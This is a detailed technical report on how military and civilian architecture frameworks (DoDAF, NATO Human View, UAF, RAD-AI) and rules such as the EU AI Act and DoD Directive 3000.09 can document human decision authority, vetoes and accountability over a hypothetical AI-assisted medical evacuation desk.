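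The missing decision at A2 may be the defender's best example. The 2015 volume distinguishes a rule from its description, and treats the description as information that an activity can produce. It allows OV-6c to cover the production of these descriptions. The architect could therefore add a "set urgency threshold" activity, assign it to a senior medical officer once the commander has appointed one, and show the written threshold as its output. The threshold would then constrain "set urgency". The standard views would show a named post deciding in advance who waits, with no change to the metamodel.

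Architects may extend the standard material where it does not cover what they need. They can annotate SV-5a with performers. They can add a new kind of relationship to OV-4 if they define it in AV-2, the dictionary that accompanies every description. The officials who run a process can also agree with the architect on a "fit-for-purpose" view designed for their own needs.

Nearly all the helpful features are optional in DoDAF, so this is a better defence of what the framework permits than of what it requires. Two architects could both follow the framework when describing the same desk, yet P3 could be easy to find in one architect's views and hardly appear in the other's. A headquarters that wants P3 to be easy to find would have to specify the views in writing, including the lanes and annotations.

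Some of the loss is also unavoidable. According to the 2015 volume, judgment in applying doctrine "cannot be precisely modeled", except perhaps as rules about when other rules apply. The architect should not try to diagram how P3 weighs bad weather against a casualty's chances, because no diagram will capture it. The views only need to show that P3 is responsible for that judgment.

### Which entries of the decision record fit

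The architect can now go through P3's decision record and look for a place for each entry.

| Entry | Place in DoDAF | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Activity in OV-5b | Nothing |
| Role | Performer of that activity in OV-5b | Nothing, if the architect names the post |
| Source of authority | Agreement between performers, in the metamodel | A standard operational view that includes it |
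| Model outputs seen | Message from M4 in SV-10c | A mark separating a model's proposal from a reported fact |
| Other information | Needlines in OV-2, data requirements in DIV-2 | Nothing |
| Time available | Time measure in OV-6c | Nothing |
| Options | Branches after the activity in OV-5b | Nothing |
| Default on silence | Rule in OV-6a, timer in OV-6b | Nothing |
| Who is accountable | Only the performer of the activity | A relation for someone who answers without acting |

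Most of the record fits, more than the SV-5a alone would suggest. The entry for the source of authority also nearly fits. The glossary in the Department of Defense's 2015 volume describes responsibility as a link between a performer and an activity, under an agreement between an "authority" performer and the one who does the work. The commander's written order to P3 is close to that. But the metamodel diagrams for OV-2 to OV-6c do not include the agreement, so the order could be in the database without appearing in any of the operational views.

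DoDAF needs an extension to record accountability. In DoDAF, a performer capable of responsibility answers for the actions it performs. At the desk, the headquarters commander answers for launches that P3 approves but performs none of them. If the architect records this by making the commander a performer of "approve launch", the diagram will show two people approving launches. A new relation, perhaps called "answers for", would keep the two roles separate.

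Veto points also need an added relation. OV-5b can show P4's refusal as an activity with two outcomes, which is enough for someone reading the diagram. But DoDAF has no standard relation to show that one performer may stop another's activity, so nobody can query the data for every step that a person can stop. The architect could add a "may stop" relation between a post and an activity, and define it in AV-2 together with "answers for". If the data also includes "delay evacuation" as an activity, a search for activities that lack both relations would find it.

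## Adding views of human roles, tasks and handovers

The "may stop" and "answers for" relations would record what P3 has the right to do, but not whether the officer in that post can read a threat report, has just worked eleven hours, or has anyone to call about a doubtful proposal. Specialists in *human systems integration*, which means designing a system to suit the people who run and maintain it, have complained about this gap since DoDAF first appeared. They and others have proposed extra views and tables that the headquarters could add to its description of the desk.

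### The NATO Human View

DoDAF's operational views include human roles and activities, and later editions let an architect enter a person as a performer. In *Where Are the People?*, Handley and Knapp (2014) object that knowing which functions belong to people is not enough to judge whether those people can carry them out. An analyst with only DoDAF's data cannot estimate how the crew will affect the system's performance, what staffing and training will cost, or what abilities the operators will need.

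An international panel of systems engineers and human-integration specialists designed NATO's Human View, which has eight parts, to supply that information. Holly Handley, an engineer at Old Dominion University in Virginia, and R. J. Smillie described the view in a 2008 paper.

| Part | What it holds | Example from the evacuation desk |
|---|---|---|
| HV-A, concept | An overview of what people do in the system | The story of one evacuation, from call to take-off |
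| HV-B, constraints | Human limits that affect roles and tasks | Qualifications and shift lengths |
| HV-C, tasks | The activities that people carry out | "Check form", "approve launch" |
| HV-D, roles | Job functions and the tasks that belong to them | Watch officer, launch authority |
| HV-E, human network | Who communicates with whom, including across sites and shifts | The briefing at a change of watch |
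| HV-F, training | What people must learn, and how | A course for P2 on common transcription errors |
| HV-G, metrics | Standards for human performance | The share of wrong forms that P2 corrects |
| HV-H, human dynamics | How all of this plays out over time | What P3 does when six proposals arrive at once |

Handley and a colleague later worked out an order for building the parts. The architect starts with the concept, then develops tasks and roles together, because each helps define the other. The network and the metrics come next, usually with help from specialists. The architect then matches real people to the roles and finds out what training they lack. The dynamics part draws on all the others, often through a simulation.

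Here are three of the parts for P2 and P3. The shift length and the number of forms are assumptions.

| Part | P2, watch officer | P3, launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Checks the form and may correct it; has no say over the urgency rating | Approves or rejects each proposed flight, under the commander's written order |
| Human network | Briefs the next watch officer; has no direct link to the medic or to P3 | Answers to the headquarters commander; reaches P4 only through M5 |
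| Constraints | Needs basic medical vocabulary; works twelve hours; checks up to twenty forms an hour | Must be qualified to judge weather and threats; has two minutes per proposal; has no deputy at night |

The constraints already raise practical problems. At twenty forms an hour, P2 has three minutes for each, and fatigue may make the checks worse in the last hour than in the first. P3 has no deputy at night, so any proposal that arrives while P3 is out of the room will lapse.

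The HV-E network for this four-person desk is nearly empty because it covers communication between humans, while the medic's words reach P2 through M1 and M2, and P3's approval reaches P4 through M5. As in OV-2, a direct line from the medic to P2 would hide M1 and M2, so it would be better to leave the gap visible or add the models to the diagram. Either way, the headquarters would see that its officers have no means of checking anything with one another.

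HV-C has a more serious limit for composite AI systems. It includes only the tasks that people do, so it would leave out "set urgency". The Human View describes P2 and P3 much more fully than DoDAF does, but it would not draw attention to the delay in A2, where no person has a task.

Britain also produced its own set of these views for MODAF, with different letters. *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF) Human Views* (Hause, 2016) lists the British HV-C as the structure of human interaction, HV-D as organisation, HV-E as functions and tasks, and HV-F as roles and competencies. If a contract asks for "an HV-C", one architect could therefore deliver a list of tasks and another a communications diagram.

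### Fitting the Human View into DoDAF

The panel designed the Human View for DoDAF 1.0, which specified a set of finished diagrams and tables. Under version 2.0, released in 2009, the architect instead collects data according to the metamodel and draws whatever views people need from that data. In a 2012 paper, Handley aligned the Human View with the new metamodel so that architects could produce each part of the view as a fit-for-purpose view.

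For the desk, this should keep the human views consistent with the other views, so a change to "approve launch" in OV-5b would also appear in the tasks part. If a headquarters kept its human-factors data in a separate spreadsheet, staff would have to remember to update it.

Handley and Knapp then showed how the Human View could support the design of an intelligence crew for aircraft that carry many sensors and fly for long periods. The mix of sensors changes during a mission, so the crew has to swap tasks without losing track of the work. The network diagram shows a mission manager supervising screeners and analysts, with two-hour rotations and procedures for each hand-off. Analysts recorded the existing crew, worked out what other arrangements would require of each operator, and then used a simulation to accept or reject each arrangement.

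This shows that the method can provide input for a simulation, which would be useful for testing P3's two minutes. It is weak evidence that the Human View leads to better crews, because Handley and Knapp give no performance figures and no comparison with a crew designed without it. Their measures concern workload, skills and staffing, so the example doesn't test whether a reader could tell who had the authority to decide.

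They give no official reason why DoDAF has no human viewpoint of its own. The department may have thought such a viewpoint unnecessary once architects could enter people as performers and design fit-for-purpose views, but that is a guess based on how the framework developed. By 2014 the US Army had begun to build the Human View into its procedures. Handley and Knapp expected programmes to use it in JCIDS, the Pentagon's requirements process. The Pentagon has since closed JCIDS, so a programme team that wants the Human View now will probably have to ask for it by name.

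### Posts, duties and commands in UAF

UAF has a separate viewpoint for people, called the personnel viewpoint. Matthew Hause, an engineer at the software company PTC, traces it to human-factors work at the British Ministry of Defence and NATO. According to Hause, an analysis for MODAF found that the framework already contained 95 per cent of the elements that human-factors views needed. If so, a personnel viewpoint helps mainly by gathering scattered information in one place and prompting someone to fill it in.

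OMG's *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF) Domain Metamodel* (2024), from the Object Management Group, defines the main elements and relations as follows.

| Term | Definition | Example from the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Post | "A type of job title or position that a person can fill" | Launch authority |
| Responsibility | "The type of duty required of a Person or Organization" | Rejecting unsafe flights |
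| Competence | "A specific set of abilities defined by knowledge, skills and aptitude" | Reading threat reports |
| Command | "asserts that one OrganizationalResource commands another" | Headquarters commander to P3 |
| Control | "asserts that one PhysicalResource controls another PhysicalResource" | P4 to the aircraft |

An *organisational resource* is a person, post, organisation or duty. A *physical resource* is a wider category that also includes equipment and software. These definitions come from the November 2024 text. OMG's *UAF — Unified Architecture Framework* page dates the formal edition of version 1.3 to April 2026, so an architect should take the final wording from that edition.

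Some of this goes well beyond DoDAF. The manual from No Magic, a modelling software company, defines a command relation for MODAF and NAF but marks it as not applicable to DoDAF. UAF can also link a named person to a post with start and end dates, whereas DoDAF's organisation chart excludes individuals. With those dates, accident investigators could look up who was the launch authority at the time.

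A command relation is only useful if architects apply it consistently. Hause's slides describe the rescue of a yacht in distress, a case similar to the evacuation desk. One diagram labels every message between the rescuers "Command", even when a pilot or a searcher is only reporting progress to a superior. If the desk's architect did the same, a search of the data would show P4 commanding P3 every time the aircraft reports its position. The slides predate the first formal version of UAF by a year, so later practice may be better, but the mistake is easy to make because reports and orders are drawn with the same arrow.

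### Whether UAF can record a veto

None of UAF's personnel definitions covers a veto, so an architect who wants to record that P3 may reject M4's proposal would have to adapt something else.

A command won't work here because OMG's *Unified Architecture Framework Modeling Language (UAFML)* (2024) requires both ends of a command to be organisational resources, and M4 is software. The architect could instead give P3's post a duty called "reject unsafe proposals". But the relation that assigns duties can point only to a duty, a project or a project milestone, so only its name would connect P3's duty to M4 or the proposal. The architect must also label the assignment "manager" or "responsible owner". The 2024 text gives both labels the same definition, which concerns flows between resources and looks like a copying error.

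Control comes closer because it can connect a person to software, so "P3 controls M5" would be a valid entry. But OMG's example of control is a driver setting a vehicle's speed and direction, whereas P3 can only let an order through or stop it. The relation can also run from software to a person. M5 sends the order to the aircraft commander (P4), so an architect could enter "M5 controls P4" without breaking any rule, even though P4 may refuse the order.

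The best available place to record P3's power to stop an order is a written rule attached to M5's function: "Send no order without P3's approval." Readers will understand the rule, but a query could not distinguish it from a rule about radio frequencies, so the headquarters would still need to add a "may stop" relation, as it would in DoDAF.

UAF does better on accountability. Its "owns" relation lets a person, post or organisation own an operational activity without performing it. The headquarters commander could own "approve launch" while P3 carries it out, which is roughly what the "answers for" relation would do. The senior medical officer could own "set urgency" even though M3 performs the whole activity. OMG does not explain what ownership involves, so the headquarters should write its own definition.

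An AI agent cannot hold a responsibility in UAF, because the relation that assigns one must start from an actual person, post or organisation, and only a person can fill a post. M3 may still perform functions, since OMG allows a function's performer to be human or machine. A modelling tool that enforces these constraints should therefore reject an entry that makes M3 responsible for urgency ratings, and the architect would have to look for a human. This safeguard is useful, but a hurried architect could bypass it by entering P2.

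### People in NAF 4.1

Although a NATO panel designed the Human View, NAF 4.1 has no viewpoint named for personnel. Its viewpoints cover capabilities, services, logical and physical descriptions of the system, and management of the architecture itself. NATO relies on UAF or ArchiMate for the metamodel. An architect who picks UAF can use its definitions of posts, duties and commands, but will have the same difficulty with vetoes. ArchiMate has its own elements and relations, so two teams could both follow NAF and record P3's authority differently. A headquarters that wants to compare descriptions should specify the metamodel as well as the framework.

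NAF's method also lists a human-factors representative among those who should take part when a project compares alternative architectures. For the previous stage, when the architect describes the alternatives, it lists security and safety architects but nobody for human factors. A specialist who first sees the plans for the desk during the comparison might have to choose between two designs that both send low-urgency cases to an unwatched queue. The headquarters can avoid this by inviting the specialist to that earlier stage.

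### Paired OODA diagrams

The views so far describe posts and tasks separately from the models that people work with. *Paired OODA diagrams* show them side by side. OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) is the US Air Force officer John Boyd's description of decision-making. In a 2022 paper on military aviation, LaMonica, Drnec and Miller gave the person and the machine an OODA loop each. The loops exchange information as they run, possibly at very different speeds. Here is a pair for the launch decision.

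| Step | M4, planner | P3, launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads the form and the aircraft positions | Reads the proposal and the weather and threat reports |
| Orient | Estimates the time and risk of each route | Judges whether the proposal makes sense tonight |
| Decide | Picks one aircraft and one route | Approves or rejects |
| Act | Displays the proposal | Sends the answer to M5 |

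The pairing shows that P3 starts observing only after M4 has decided. M4 may also finish its loop in a second and start again. If an aircraft moves while P3 is still reading, M4 could replace the proposal, and P3 might approve a different flight from the one shown a moment earlier.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, turn these diagrams into a way of finding such problems before anyone builds the system. Their method has five steps:

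1. Draw the activities in swim lanes, including those of the person and the machine.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Check each of these handovers against a general list of failures.
4. Reword the failures to fit the system in question.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from looking at a handover in different ways. One way is to ask whether people will use the machine's output as its designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. Another is to ask about the accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness of the machine's behaviour.

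Larwood and colleagues try the method on an invented air-traffic system. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and an AI recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller may accept the recommendation or use another plan. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft with a fuel emergency missed a chance to land earlier while the controller was handling a heavy, complex workload.

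Larwood and colleagues list several possible failures at the handover from the AI to the controller. The recommended sequence might keep changing, or the controller might be unable to understand it or take too long to do so. An incomprehensible recommendation could result from unusual data at the edge of what the AI was built for, or from an AI that changes its answer after a tiny change in the input. A controller who often sees such recommendations may begin to ignore them all, or may accept them without understanding them. Possible remedies include better training, monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance, and a warning when conditions approach the edge of the AI's range. Larwood and colleagues admit that this edge can be hard to detect.

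The six questions work well on the handover from M2 to P2, where the missing "not" reaches a person for the only time.

| Question | Possible failure in the form that P2 receives |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The form records normal breathing when the medic reported the opposite |
| Bias | Errors are more common for medics with certain accents |
| Variability | The same transcript produces a different form each time |
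| Stability | One missing word reverses the meaning of an entry |
| Uncertainty | A guess looks the same as a word that M1 heard clearly |
| Robustness | The forms get much worse when there is rotor noise on the call |

A simple way to address the question about uncertainty would be to highlight form entries that depend on words M1 recognised with low confidence, so that P2 knows where to look. This wouldn't catch every error, because M1 may assign high confidence to a wrong word.

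Because this method starts from existing handovers between people and machines, it can miss places where a handover is needed but absent. A low-urgency case goes straight from M3 to the queue, so the architect has no handover to examine for the delay. The architect would find the delay only by tracing P2's failures forward, and Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for doing so. The error also starts with M1 and passes to M2 before any person sees it, so for a composite system it would be sensible to extend the list to handovers between models.

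Larwood and colleagues work through an air-traffic example but report no trial of the method. We do not yet know whether engineers who use it find more failures, or more serious ones, than engineers who just discuss the diagram with an experienced controller.

### Interdependence tables

An *interdependence analysis table* compares what each task requires with what each team member can do. It comes from *coactive design*, a method for designing people and robots to work together that Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014. *Towards a Meta-Model to Specify and Design Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2019) extends the table to larger teams. For each task, the extended table lists the abilities required, a primary agent that does the work, a secondary agent that could help or take over, and each agent's abilities. An agent may be a person or a machine.

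The last column sets out what the two agents need from each other. Each should be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it when necessary. In Schneider and colleagues' example, an aircraft flies a search pattern with the autopilot as the primary agent and the pilot as the secondary one. Both can control the aircraft and follow the route, but only the pilot understands threats. This difference in ability creates a requirement that the pilot be able to limit the autopilot so that it keeps clear of threats and bad weather.

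A shortened version for the desk could look like this.

| Task | Primary | Could support or take over | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check form | P2 | M1, by marking doubtful words | The marks must appear on the form |
| Set urgency | M3 | P2, with medical training | P2 must see the rating and be able to change it before the case joins the queue |
| Propose flight | M4 | P3 | P3 must see the options that M4 rejected |
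| Approve launch | P3 | M5, which can send orders | A way to stop M5 from sending one unprompted |

This addition addresses the delay in A2 more directly than the others do. The Human View leaves out "set urgency" because no person does it, and the paired loops have no handover where it could be examined. This addition gives the task a row, so the architect has to consider who could step in. If P2 lacks the training, the entry will be blank, and the headquarters will have to find someone else or accept that nobody can step in.

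In the row for "approve launch", a table of abilities will list M5 as a possible replacement for P3, because M5 is technically able to send an order without P3. This is dangerous because M5 has no authority to decide on a launch. The headquarters should add a column for who is authorised to take over, and name a deputy launch authority in this row.

Schneider and colleagues also use "responsibility" in a different sense from OMG. They mean something that must be done to fulfil a role, such as keeping an aircraft on its heading, and an artificial agent can do it. Under that definition M3 would be responsible for urgency, which UAF forbids. Both uses are reasonable, but a headquarters that mixed them could produce a document that appears to hold a classifier accountable for a casualty's delay. It could avoid this by using "task" for Schneider and colleagues' sense and keeping "responsibility"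 for duties that people owe.

The evidence for the extended table comes from a hypothetical reconnaissance flight with unreliable satellite navigation. The model had a pilot, a sensor operator and three artificial agents, sharing six roles, 23 responsibilities and 27 capabilities. The analysis found that some connections between an artificial agent and a human were missing. Gaps of this kind matter at A2. Students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology have also used the method in course projects. Johnson had mostly applied the original table to fairly simple work between one person and one robot. The evacuation desk has four people and five models, so the architect should expect a long table, and it would help to start with the tasks that lead to A1 and A2.

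## Recording model outputs and meeting documentation rules

The extra human views describe the headquarters' officers more fully, but the models are still plain boxes. In SV-4, the DoDAF view of what systems do, M3 would be a box labelled "rate urgency", drawn just like the box for the aircraft tracker. An architect who knows only that M3 is a system will miss most of what could go wrong with it.

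If the tracker shows an aircraft in the wrong place, it is faulty. M3 makes estimates, and some of them will be wrong even when the software works as intended. M3 can also get worse without any change to its code. Suppose it was trained on a year of cases that were mostly gunshot wounds, and the fighting then moves to a town where most casualties have burns. Its ratings may then be much less reliable. Engineers call this change in the data *drift*, and it can go unnoticed for weeks. In *RAD-AI* (2026), Larsen and Moghaddam of the University of Southern Denmark report that Uber cut the time it took to detect drift from 45 days to two by building a tool for it.

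Retraining can also make a view out of date. M3's supplier might retrain it every month, while the rest of the desk gets new software twice a year. A view that the architect finished in January could still have every box and arrow right in June but describe a version of M3 that the desk no longer uses.

### What RAD-AI adds to a diagram

RAD-AI extends two civilian documentation methods, arc42 and C4. arc42 is a template with twelve sections, widely used in European industry. C4 is a set of diagrams at four levels of detail, from a system's surroundings down to its code. Both methods fit the international standard for architecture description that NATO follows, so the headquarters could add RAD-AI's extensions as fit-for-purpose views without giving up DoDAF.

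One addition is a diagram with a line between the deterministic parts of a system, which behave predictably, and the non-deterministic parts, whose outputs are only probably right. At the desk, the five models would go on the non-deterministic side, and the radio, the tracker and the queue on the other. The most important crossing is from M3 to the queue. The queue reliably holds every case that arrives with a low rating, with no allowance for M3's estimate being wrong.

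Larsen and Moghaddam ask the architect to write a short contract for each crossing, with four parts:

- the type of output, which may be a category, a number or generated content such as text
- the confidence that the receiving side can have in it
- how often the developers update the model
- the fallback, or what happens when the model cannot give a good enough answer

The boundary diagram's version of this contract omits the output type and the update frequency but adds a "degradation profile", an undefined term that presumably means how performance falls as conditions get worse. An architect would do well to record all five items.

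RAD-AI also has a human-in-the-loop symbol, which distinguishes a person's step from ordinary software. That would fix one problem with DoDAF, where a classifier and an officer can look alike. But P2, P3 and P4 would all get the same symbol although their powers differ, so the architect should write the person's position next to it, using words the headquarters has already defined, such as "approve" or "override".

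A further addition is a table of concerns, with a row for each AI component and columns for fairness, explainability, human oversight, privacy and safety. Each cell holds a measure, the acceptable level, how often someone checks it, and the responsible party. For M3, the human oversight cell might require a medical officer to look at 95 per cent of queued cases within twenty minutes, with a weekly check of the figures. An architect who tried to fill in that cell today would find that no such officer exists, and would therefore discover the missing decision at A2. The "responsible party" could be the analyst who runs the weekly check or the commander who answers for a casualty's death, so the headquarters needs to say which it means.

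RAD-AI's new section on operations covers retraining, including what triggers it, how much of it is automatic and how people approve the result. Approving a new version of M3 may change which casualties wait, so the headquarters should complete a decision record for that approval too, even though it can look like routine maintenance.

### A boundary contract for M3

Here is a contract for the crossing from M3 to the queue. The first five rows come from RAD-AI, and the last three are additions that the desk needs. The figures are assumptions. The commander would have to create the post of duty medical officer.

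| Field | Entry for M3 |
|---|---|
| Output type | A category: low, medium or high urgency, with a confidence score |
| Confidence | Gives at least 98 of every 100 urgent cases a medium or high rating, on recorded calls that M1 and M2 have processed |
| Update frequency | Every three months, with a new test whenever M1 or M2 changes |
| Degradation | Misses more urgent cases when there is rotor noise on the call |
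| Fallback | If M3 fails, its score is low or the call is very noisy, the case goes to the duty medical officer |
| Who may change a rating | Duty medical officer |
| Default on silence | After five minutes, the case goes to M4 as urgent |
| Who approves a new version | Senior medical officer |

The entry for confidence needs the most care. One of RAD-AI's sample contracts requires a precision of at least 0.92. *Precision* is the share of a model's answers of one kind that are correct, and it can be a misleading measure here. Suppose the desk receives 1,000 calls, 100 of them urgent. M3 rates 880 calls as low urgency and is right about 870. The precision of its low ratings is nearly 99 per cent, well above the contract's minimum. But the other ten calls are urgent, so one urgent casualty in ten goes into the queue. The contract should therefore limit the share of urgent cases that M3 misses.

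Even with the right measure, the test has to be large. If M3's true miss rate is five in every hundred urgent cases, it still has about a 12 per cent chance of passing a test on 100 urgent cases that allows up to two misses. The headquarters should state the size of the test as well as the result.

The test also has to use calls that have gone through M1 and M2. If M3's supplier tests it on accurate forms, M3 could pass and still give a low rating to the casualty who was "not breathing well", because the form it received was wrong. Separate contracts for the three models would not solve this. If M1, M2 and M3 are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right in only about 86 per cent of cases.

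Larsen and Moghaddam consider errors that spread from one component to the next. In one of their scenarios, the data drift well outside the normal range for more than twelve hours, and the downstream components must then switch to their fallbacks within two hours. That delay might be acceptable for a bus network, but at the desk it could mean fourteen hours of bad ratings.

They list three kinds of fallback: a fixed rule, the last good answer, and referral to a person. Reusing the last good answer makes sense for a traffic forecast, but for M3 it would mean giving one casualty the previous casualty's rating. Referral to a person is better if someone is there, so the contract needs a default for when no one responds. None of these fallbacks will catch an error that M3 makes with a high score on a quiet line.

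The architect can attach the contract to the matching row of SV-6, DoDAF's table of data exchanges. Since SV-6 may leave out exchanges inside a single product, the headquarters might have to ask separately for the contracts between M1, M2 and M3. The language model M2 and the agent M5 also need more than the contract form provides, because RAD-AI covers older kinds of machine learning, and Larsen and Moghaddam leave large language models to future work. For M5, the contract should at least list the orders it may send and the software it may use to send them.

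### What six practitioners scored

Larsen and Moghaddam asked six experienced software architects to judge how well each method covers the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI. The architects scored ten categories from 0, for no coverage, to 2, for a section or artefact that directly addresses the requirement.

| Method | Average total, out of 20 | Most common score for human oversight, out of 2 |
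|---|---|---|
| Plain arc42 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Plain C4 | 5.2 | 0 |
| arc42 with RAD-AI | 18.5 | 2 |
| C4 with RAD-AI | 14.6 | 1 |

The six agreed fairly well. The improvement is large, but close to what one would expect, because Larsen and Moghaddam designed RAD-AI to fill gaps they had already identified and then measured whether it filled them. They acknowledge this circularity.

The scores measure whether a template has a place for the required information, so a method that scores 18.5 would keep that score even if a headquarters left every field for M3 blank. The practitioners didn't have to document a system, so the scores can't show whether architects would fill in the fields correctly or whether anyone would notice a wrong entry. Larsen and Moghaddam also caution that a high score does not make the documents legally sufficient. They are planning a study in which 10 to 15 architects document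 real systems, which would be much better evidence.

Their other test used published descriptions of AI platforms at Uber and Netflix to check coverage of ten AI-related concerns, such as drift detection and the origin of data. At each company, plain arc42 and C4 partly covered two concerns and fully covered none, while RAD-AI fully covered eight and partly covered the other two. They call the pattern of gaps identical and conclude that the frameworks themselves are at fault. The totals are identical, but the partly covered concerns differ between the companies. More importantly for the desk, none of the ten is about who may decide or stop something. The nearest is "responsible AI / fairness", which RAD-AI only partly covered at both companies.

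### An earlier attempt at consistency

RAD-AI gives architects more to document, and more documents can contradict one another. Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione (2022) had already concentrated on that problem in *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks*, working with a European research project on deep learning in networks of connected devices. In February 2021 they asked eleven specialists what such systems need from an architecture framework. The group wanted to add data scientists and lawmakers to the usual stakeholders. From the workshops and the literature, Heyn and colleagues concluded that existing frameworks could not accommodate all the views that AI requires, partly because the people who wrote the standards had not foreseen views on matters such as explainability.

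Heyn and colleagues proposed four rules for building a consistent framework from whatever views a project needs, but did not design the views themselves. They expressed the rules in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through objects and the arrows between them. The approach groups views by concern and level of detail, and keeps track of the relations between them.

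At the desk, this would matter whenever M3 changed. If a new version sent twice as many doubtful cases to the duty medical officer, the contract for M3 would be up to date, but the human view might still show the officer's old workload. A framework with explicit links between the two views could prompt the architect to check it. RAD-AI is more practical for an architect who needs a form to fill in now, and it draws on four more years of work on AI documentation. The older paper is still useful as a warning that somebody has to maintain the links between the forms.

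### The EU AI Act

The law behind the practitioners' scores is the EU AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. It would not apply to the evacuation desk, because Article 2 excludes AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", so if the army lent the desk to a flood relief effort, the Act could apply to that use. It would also apply if the supplier sold M3 to a civilian ambulance service in the EU. Annex III of the Act lists triage of emergency patients and setting priorities for sending out emergency services as high-risk uses.

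An ambulance service would have more time to prepare than Larsen and Moghaddam expected in March 2026, when they gave the deadline for high-risk documentation as 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU postponed the deadline in an amending law that took effect on 27 July. The Slovenian regulator's guide, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that the rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which adds that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards before the duties began.

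Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. One item is a description of the architecture that explains how the software components "build on or feed into each other". A good diagram with some explanation could probably satisfy that item. A diagram is not enough for the items on training data, test results, cybersecurity and the assessment of the human oversight the system needs.

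Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the 2024 text, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For an ambulance service that uses M3, they would look like this.

| What the dispatcher must be able to do | What a diagram could show | What else the service would need |
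|---|---|---|
| Understand M3's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Who has the monitoring screen | Training and test results |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on M3 too much | Very little | Training, and trials with deliberate errors |
| Interpret the rating correctly | What information accompanies the rating | Tests with real dispatchers |
| Ignore, override or reverse the rating | The step at which the dispatcher can change it | Enough time, and permission to use it |
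| Intervene in M3 or stop it safely | The stop control and what it affects | A rehearsal, with a plan for cases already waiting |

A diagram alone could not satisfy Article 14, because most of it concerns what a person is able to do. Experiments would be needed to find out whether dispatchers would notice a wrong rating.

The Act's division of duties could also leave decision authority undocumented. The developer writes the Annex IV file, but Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. M3's supplier could therefore produce a complete file that describes an "authorised dispatcher" even though a particular ambulance service has never authorised one. The service should keep its own decision record alongside the supplier's file and name a specific post in the role field.

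### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover a desk that dispatches medical aircraft, but its requirements for what a developer must prove about people are still worth reading.

Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on circumstances. The article describes "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, as equally ambiguous. There is a good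 argument for flexibility, since a missile defence battery and a patrol drone leave people very different amounts of time to decide. But without an agreed definition, an architect cannot look up how much human judgment to show in a diagram.

The directive sets more exact requirements for the operator's screen. The screen must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An activity diagram with separate lanes for person and machine would be a sensible starting point for the design, though it would not show that a trained operator understands the finished screen.

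Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon is made available for operational use. The first review checks that the design includes the capabilities people need to exercise judgment, and good architecture views could supply much of the evidence. By the second review, the developer must have demonstrated that the capabilities, screens, training and procedures allow people to exercise judgment. A diagram alone cannot demonstrate this. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

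Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, and the exemptions depend partly on what a person does. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself, but an operator can stop it. This is close to the difference between approval and override. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if the military does not intend them to act autonomously in any mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt only for certain kinds of defence against equipment such as missiles. The Department of Defense tells its acquisition office to make sure programmes document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption.

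An approval step in a drawing can therefore affect how closely senior officials examine a weapon, but the step may exist only in the operating procedures. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If units use the drone this way, a diagram with an approval box would be accurate, but a change of procedure could make it inaccurate with no change to the hardware. The architect should record whether the software enforces the approval or the crew only has orders to wait for it.

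The directive also requires new reviews if an approved weapon's algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Testers must examine each new operating state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another full operational test. SV-10b, the DoDAF view of a system's states, would help testers see these changes, but it wouldn't show that a retrained model now makes different choices within the same state.

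The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so anyone applying the directive should check for a newer edition. Parts of the 2023 edition's safety and cybersecurity requirements also rely on the JCIDS Manual, which the Pentagon has since ordered the Joint Staff to rescind.

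The biggest open question for composite systems is where a weapon system begins. Just Security notes that AI increasingly advises on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon, and that it is unclear where software that plans and carries out several steps would fall under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Under a broad definition, an architect would have to document the models that supply a weapon's targets as carefully as the weapon itself. That seems right, because an early mistake at the evacuation desk can affect much later steps.

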